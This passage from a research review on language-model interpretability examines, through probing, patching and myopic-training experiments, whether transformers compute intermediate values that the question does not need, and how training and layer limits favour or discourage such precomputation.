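The drop in the 2026 version is most likely due to a change in the probe's data. Kudo and colleagues made sure that no sum in the probe's training problems appeared in its test problems, so the probe could not succeed by memorizing sums. Only 110 sums and differences of two digits have a single-digit result, and 10,000 training problems would otherwise cover nearly all of them. A probe could then learn a lookup table from copied digits to results, as described earlier, and the model would seem to have computed C almost perfectly, as it does in the 2024 figures, even though nothing required it.

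#### How the unneeded value compares with the needed one

The revised results cover nine models.

| Model | B (needed), before writing | C (unneeded), before writing | C, while writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7% | 43.7% | 23.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 44.3% | 40.4% | 26.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 62.8% | 64.4% | 32.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.6% | 47.8% | 29.4% |
| Yi1.5-9B | 43.5% | 36.7% | 21.2% |
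| Yi1.5-34B | 40.8% | 27.9% | 26.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 27.2% | 18.5% | 17.6% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 29.1% | 18.3% | 17.3% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 29.9% | 22.0% | 19.8% |

Before the model starts writing, the probe reads B, which the question needs, only 4 to 13 percentage points better than C in eight of the models, and slightly worse in Qwen2.5-32B. If low accuracy means that the model has not computed C, then it has mostly not computed B either. This weakens Kudo and colleagues' suggestion that the low accuracy for C may reflect an efficient mechanism that does not derive unnecessary variables.

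Part of the remaining gap may have causes other than whether the question needs the value. The equation for C always comes last in these problems, so there are fewer tokens after it at which a probe could find the value. The worked examples also always have their superfluous equation in the same place, which could teach the model to ignore it. But replacing them with 50 randomly generated examples barely changed the results for Qwen2.5-7B, which were then 49.4% for B and 43.3% for C.

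The large difference appears only once the model starts writing. By then B's value is in the text, so the probe can read a written digit. C's value never appears in the text, and the probe's accuracy for C falls in every model. In Llama3.1-8B and Llama3.2-3B, accuracy for C was already close to guessing. In Shalev Merin's similar version of the task, always guessing the most common value scored 20%.

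The probe's 64% accuracy for an unneeded value in Qwen2.5-32B could mean that the model computes some sums while reading, or that the probe estimates the sum from copies of its terms. Kudo and colleagues did not distinguish between these explanations.

#### Which states the written answer uses

Kudo and colleagues also used patching to find where the written values come from, this time on problems without a superfluous equation. In Qwen2.5-7B, they replaced the states at one equation at a time, in blocks of four layers. Replacing the states at "B = 2 + 3" in the problem had almost no effect on the "B = 5" that the model wrote later, but replacing the states at the copy of the equation in the model's own reasoning did change it. The model evidently adds the numbers after repeating them. In several models from other families, the original equation had a weak influence on the written value.

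A model that writes out its steps can delay computing a value, because each equation appears again just before the model needs the result. Researchers have to make models answer directly to find out whether they compute values early when they can't delay.

### Answering without written steps

Shalev Merin ran this test in the re-examination of Kudo and colleagues' claim described earlier. Qwen2.5-7B had to answer immediately after the question, and it got 69% of random problems right. So it either worked out B at some point between reading the equation and answering, or found the answer without treating B as a separate step.

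If the model computes B at its equation and carries the result forward, either the value passes through the five tokens in between or the answer position reads it directly from the equation. The five tokens are the semicolon, the letter in the question, the question mark, and the "A" and "=" that begin the answer. Shalev Merin replaced the whole state at all five tokens, in every layer, with the states from another problem.

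The pairs of problems have the same answer but different values of B. For example:

- A = 1 + B and B = 3 + 2, so B is 5 and A is 6
- A = 2 + B and B = 2 + 2, so B is 4 and A is 6

If the states at the five tokens contained B, moving them from the second problem into the first would make the model add 1 and 4 and answer 5. Neither problem has this answer, so a 5 would be clear evidence that the move had transferred B alone.

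The model gave the predicted answer in 0.3% of 1,000 pairs that differed in the first number of B's equation, and in 0.2% of 1,000 pairs that differed in the second. These rates rose to 90% and 88% when Shalev Merin instead replaced the state at the differing number. The answer therefore depends on the original numbers, but not on a separate value of B held at the tokens in between. Replacing a number's state had little effect after layer 23 of 28, so the model seems to read the numbers directly and combine them late.

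#### A weak signal just before the answer

Shalev Merin repeated the test with pairs that have different answers but the same number added to B, because pairs with the same answer cannot be used to tell whether the five tokens carry the answer itself. The model gave the other problem's answer in 8.1% and 8.3% of pairs, below the 10% threshold that Shalev Merin had set in advance for a positive result.

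Most of the effect came from the "=" just before the answer. Replacing that token alone changed the answer in 5–6% of pairs, while replacing the other four together changed it in 1–2%. The model may therefore start combining the numbers one token early, but still after it has read the question.

The model could also have computed B at the end of B's equation, and the answer position could have read it from there. This is hard to test because the token at the end of the equation is the second number in the sum, so the state there also contains a copy of that number. Replacing the whole state changed the answer as predicted in 87% of pairs, but replacing only the copy of the number did so in 88%. Replacing the part that encodes B, while leaving the copies in place, did so in 4%. The answer position therefore seems to get little or no information about B from the end of the equation.

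Yet a probe could read B with up to 0.58 accuracy at the last token of the question, even though replacing that token's state had no effect on the answer. So if a probe could read an unneeded value such as C with similar accuracy, that would not show that the model had computed it for later use.

Shalev Merin did not include superfluous equations, so the re-test gives only indirect evidence about them. A model that does not carry forward a sum it will need probably doesn't prepare an unnecessary one either. This inference is limited to one model and to single-digit problems that it answered correctly. It also assumes that the model treats both sums alike while reading, which is reasonable when the question comes last and either sum could be needed.

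### Earlier conclusions and larger models

Some evidence from pretrained models goes against on-demand computation. In Li's refund experiment, described earlier, Llama-3.1-8B combined a rule with an account's role before it reached the request, and its later decision depended on the stored result. The task may explain the difference, since a customer-service prompt suggests what the request will be about, while a list of equations or boxes gives little indication of which one the question will be about.

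Models can also settle on an answer before they write their reasoning. Kudo and colleagues cite work by Cox, whose probe could predict the answer to some yes-or-no questions, including ones about sports, from the model's state at the end of the prompt. They point out that a model can answer such questions from general knowledge. The probe had difficulty predicting the answer on Cox's logical deduction task. These results do not show that the model derives unneeded facts, because the probe predicts the answer to the question asked, after the model has seen that question.

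Model size affects the results in some of these studies, but not consistently. The unneeded value C was easier to read in Qwen2.5-32B than in Qwen2.5-7B, but harder in Yi1.5-34B than in Yi1.5-9B. CodeLlama-13B usually lost an object that had been removed and put back, while Llama-3.1-70B almost never did. Gemma-2-27B has the same four groups of heads as Gemma-2-9B, but *A Implies B* reports that the larger model does more of the work in parallel and has additional heads for "and" and "or".

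The largest model in these experiments has 70 billion parameters, and the newest family, Qwen3, dates from 2025. The direct probes for unneeded values cover only box contents and one-step sums, and none was run on the strongest models of late 2026, which can solve far harder problems and may have more capacity to work out consequences while reading. Repeating the box experiment on such a model, with probes in the middle layers at each operation, would show whether it still works out what a box contains only after the query.

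## Why training would favor or discourage unneeded derivations

A language model learns by predicting the next token, and an unneeded fact rarely helps predict it. If a prompt has just defined D and the next token is a period, computing D's value does not make the period easier to predict. Training can still favor computing D at that point, because the model may use the result to predict later tokens.

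### How later errors change earlier computations

During training, the loss measures how poor the model's predictions are, and the gradient shows how changing each weight would change the loss. Through attention, the model can use the state at D's position when it makes predictions at later positions, so the errors in those predictions depend partly on what it computed at D.

Let gᵢⱼ be the part of the gradient that comes from the effect of the computation at position i on the loss at position j. Under a causal mask, a computation affects only its own position and later ones, so

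gradient = Σᵢ (gᵢᵢ + Σⱼ﹥ᵢ gᵢⱼ)

The term gᵢᵢ improves the prediction at position i, and the inner sum improves later predictions. If the model gets a question about E wrong because D's value was unavailable, the inner sum can change the weights so that the model computes D when it reads D's definition.

A result can also help later without any such adjustment. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes pre-caching from breadcrumbs. In pre-caching, the model computes something for later use even though it is irrelevant to the current prediction. Computing D just before a period would be an example. Breadcrumbs are results that the model computes for the current prediction but that also happen to help later. For example, a model that works out "Paris" to complete "The capital of France is" can reuse that result in the next sentence.

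To measure pre-caching, Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" models by removing the inner sum from the gradient. A myopic model can read its earlier states, but training does not optimize those states for use at later positions.

### Storing values that usually go unused

In Wu and colleagues' synthetic task, each position n receives a random number xₙ and a switch that is on with probability p. If the switch is off, the correct output is xₙ. If it is on, the correct output is

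sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)

A model can compute one sine at each position and store it, although the current output never requires it. Otherwise, it has to compute ten sines at once when the switch is on, which is much harder for the two-layer models in the experiment. When the probability p that the switch is on at each position is 0.01, the chance that none of the next ten positions needs a given sine is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%.

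| p | Chance that a stored sine goes unused | Error, ordinary model | Error, myopic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 35% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 3% | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 0% | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

A model that always answered zero would have an error of 1.26, so the myopic models learned little or nothing. The ordinary models did well even when they would never use most of the sines. Linear probes could read sin(10xₙ) at position n after the first layer. The probes could not have calculated it from a copy of xₙ, because sin(10xₙ) has almost no linear correlation with xₙ.

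A transformer can therefore learn to compute values that it will probably not need. This task favors doing so unusually strongly, since each value takes one operation and the model cannot easily make up the missed computation later. More training would probably not have helped the myopic models, since their error stayed at its initial level throughout training, according to a reply by one of the researchers in *Distillation of ‘Do language models plan for future tokens’* (2024).

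### Much less pre-caching in ordinary text

Wu and colleagues then trained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on short passages of ordinary text. The ordinary model's loss was 3.28 and the myopic model's was 3.40. A model that could not read earlier tokens had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of reading them. Most of what GPT-2 stores for later therefore seems to be breadcrumbs.

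The difference between myopic and ordinary training grew with size in Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. These runs started from models that had already gone through ordinary training, so the larger models may simply have had more pre-caching to unlearn.

Pre-caching mattered more in arithmetic. Wu and colleagues trained models to multiply numbers of up to five digits, padded with zeros to either five or ten digits. The extra zeros add no information, but they give the model more positions at which to compute. With the longer padding, the ordinary model's accuracy on problems with two five-digit numbers rose to 99%, while the myopic model's fell from 39% to 5%.

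Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, also found that model size affects planning. They gave Qwen3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to anticipate "accountant" to choose "an" over "a". The 14-billion-parameter model usually chose "an" when it was correct, while the 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter models always chose "a". Even the larger models seldom planned far ahead when completing rhyming couplets. These experiments concern words that the model is about to write, so they provide little evidence about facts it will never mention.

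### Results that carry over from other positions

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, add another explanation. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so if it learns to compute something where that helps, it may also compute it where it doesn't. They call this circuit sharing. For the state at a given layer and position, they divide the gradient into three parts:

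- The direct part passes through that state to the prediction of the next token.
- The pre-cached part passes through that state to later predictions.
- The shared part does not pass through that state, but it changes weights that the model also uses to compute it.

To find out which part of the training updates produced a feature, they train a model and fit a probe for the feature. They then repeat the training run exactly and measure how far each part of each update moves the probe's reading toward its final value.

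Rofin and colleagues first tested these ideas on a task in which ten random tokens come before the answer, which is whichever token most often followed "A". Noting that the previous token was "A" doesn't help the model predict the next random token, but the model needs this information later for the answer. Ordinary models reached 99–100% accuracy and myopic ones 76%. They also trained models with separate weights for the random tokens and the answers, which prevents sharing between the two. The feature was hardest to detect with probes in models that were myopic and also had separate weights.

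The next experiment used a six-layer model that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Some pieces could change color without affecting which moves are legal next, so the model does not need to track them for its next prediction. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for how much each part of the gradient contributed to tracking a piece.

| Part of the gradient | Pieces that affect the next legal moves | Pieces that do not |
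|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

The direct part did not measurably help the model track the irrelevant pieces, but the other two parts did, and the shared part probably contributed most. Probes also read the irrelevant pieces less accurately than the relevant ones. The figures come from a single training run. Also, a piece that is irrelevant now may matter several moves later, whereas a fact on a branch that the question never uses will not.

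In four-layer models trained on children's stories, myopic training raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, a much larger increase than in GPT-2. But features such as parts of speech hardly depended on pre-caching.

#### Immediate and later effects in Gemma 2

Retraining a large model in this way would be too expensive, so Rofin and colleagues used a simpler test on Gemma 2 2B, a pretrained Google model. They removed one feature at a time at a single token and measured how much the model's predictions changed. For each of 14,565 features, they calculated

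Q = total change in later predictions / change in the next prediction

A high Q suggests pre-caching. Features related to code, mathematics or the structure of text were more common at both extremes of Q. The highest value, about 13,700, belonged to a feature for programming terms such as class and method definitions. Q describes the finished model, so it does not show which part of the gradient produced a feature.

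Features with a high Q contributed less than other features to a linear probe's predictions of tokens up to five places ahead. A probe's success at predicting a later token is therefore weak evidence that the model prepared for that token.

None of these experiments tested deduction. Pre-caching and circuit sharing are established causes of features that don't help predict the next token, but the idea that they also make models derive unneeded facts is a conjecture.

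### The chance that a precomputed value is useful

Training should favor precomputing a value more strongly when questions need it more often. Suppose a prompt defines six quantities and then asks about one of them. The model can't determine which values it will need until it reaches the query. Each quantity is useful if the query asks about it or about something that depends on it.

| Quantity | Queries that need it | All queries equally likely | 90% of queries about F | Query about F comes first |
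|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 4 | all six | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| B = A + 1 | B, C | 33% | 4% | 0% |
| C = 2 × B | C | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| D = A + 3 | D, E, F | 50% | 94% | 100% |
| E = 2 × D | E, F | 33% | 92% | 100% |
| F = E + 1 | F | 17% | 90% | 100% |

The fourth column assumes that each of the other five quantities accounts for 2% of queries.

A is stated, so exhaustive derivation means computing five values. When all queries are equally likely, the average query needs only 1.5 of them, so the other 3.5 are wasted. Precomputing a value still pays on average if

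chance that the query needs it × benefit when it does > cost of computing and storing it

If the downside of precomputing a fact is a quarter as large as the benefit, a model should precompute B, D and E when all queries are equally likely, and derive C and F only when a query requires them. If 90% of queries are about F, it should precompute D, E and F and skip the other branch. Many such partial strategies lie between deriving everything and deriving only what the answer requires.

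When the query comes first and the model can tell that F does not depend on B or C, this calculation gives no reason to compute them. Yet the iGSM models tracked dependencies on unused branches almost as well with the query first. Circuit sharing could explain this, because the same weights have to trace such dependencies in other problems.

Two results fit the calculation. Wu and colleagues' model stored sines that had only about a 10% chance of being useful, which is lower than the chance for any quantity here when all queries are equally likely. Shalev Merin trained small transformers on answers that never required an intermediate value, and they did not compute it. But the models that Tang and colleagues tested kept no reliable record of each box's contents, although the question could be about any box. Keeping one may have helped those models too little, or required too many resources.

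#### A test with written inferences

Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) tested a written version of this trade-off in *Sleep-time Compute*. They gave models a math problem without its question and prompted them to write down inferences that might be useful, then gave them the question along with these notes. With ten questions about the same text, the notes reduced the average cost per question by up to a factor of 2.5, assuming that tokens written after the question cost ten times as much as earlier ones. The notes improved accuracy more when the question was easier to predict from the text.

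GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did slightly better without the notes when they could write long answers after the question. Lin and colleagues suggest that irrelevant inferences in the notes may have interfered with the models' answers. Their experiments support the calculation for inferences that a model writes out when prompted, but they do not show that training produces the same trade-off inside a model.

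### What extra derivations cost

Unneeded derivations add almost no running time, because a transformer processes the positions of a prompt in parallel and runs every layer anyway. Their drawback is that they take up layers and space.

A position can read a result only after an earlier layer has produced it. Suppose each step takes one layer and the definitions come in order. The model can then compute D, E and F in layers 1 to 3 and retrieve F at the query's position in layer 4. If it starts only at the query, it might need three layers to trace F back to A and three more to compute the values. For a chain of n steps, precomputing takes n + 1 layers and this on-demand method takes 2n. Precomputing should therefore help more on longer chains, though a model that combines steps would need fewer layers.

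Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved that putting the query late in the prompt can make a task harder for a transformer. In their task, the prompt lists a series of lookup tables and ends with a query. Each of L lookups uses the previous result, and most also use part of the query. With a causal mask, positions before the query have no access to it, so they can't determine which entries it will select. A small transformer with this mask can solve the task with L + 1 layers, but with L layers its width has to grow as a power of the prompt's length. Without the mask, a number of layers proportional to log L is enough.

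The proof has little direct bearing on real models because, as *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) points out, the limit applies only to astronomically long prompts. Yao and colleagues add that it was apparently still unknown whether a similar limit holds for simple chains of facts.

#### Competition for space in the state

The state at each position has to support the next prediction and also hold anything the model stores for later. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, tested whether these two uses compete. They gave each token a second position, so the first could store information and the second could make the prediction. This lowered the loss at every size they tried, from 53 million to 1.7 billion parameters.

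For the largest model, the loss fell from 2.458 to 2.390. A version with the same extra computation but no separation reached 2.410, so separating the two uses accounts for about 0.02 of the improvement. Storing information for later does seem to raise the loss slightly. Nobody has measured how much of that increase would come from unneeded facts.

#### Postponing work by writing

Written reasoning reduces the need to precompute. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) explains that a longer prompt lets a transformer do more computation in parallel but not more steps in sequence. To do more steps in sequence than it has layers, it has to write a token and read it back. In Chen and colleagues' task, even one layer is enough if the transformer can write out L steps.

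The models that Kudo and colleagues tested appear to do their arithmetic only when they write it out. Training on written solutions should therefore favor precomputation less than training on direct answers does. This prediction is untested for unneeded facts.

Two changes to training on iGSM-style problems would help distinguish pre-caching from circuit sharing. Myopic training would prevent errors in the solution from changing how the model processes the premises. Separate weights for premises and solutions would prevent the model from applying to the premises what it learns while writing values. If the values of unneeded quantities were readable in an ordinary model, their disappearance only under myopic training would make pre-caching the likely cause, while their disappearance only with separate weights would point to circuit sharing. A researcher could also vary how often queries concern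 one branch, from half of all problems to one in a hundred, to find out how rare those queries must be before the model stops computing that branch in advance.
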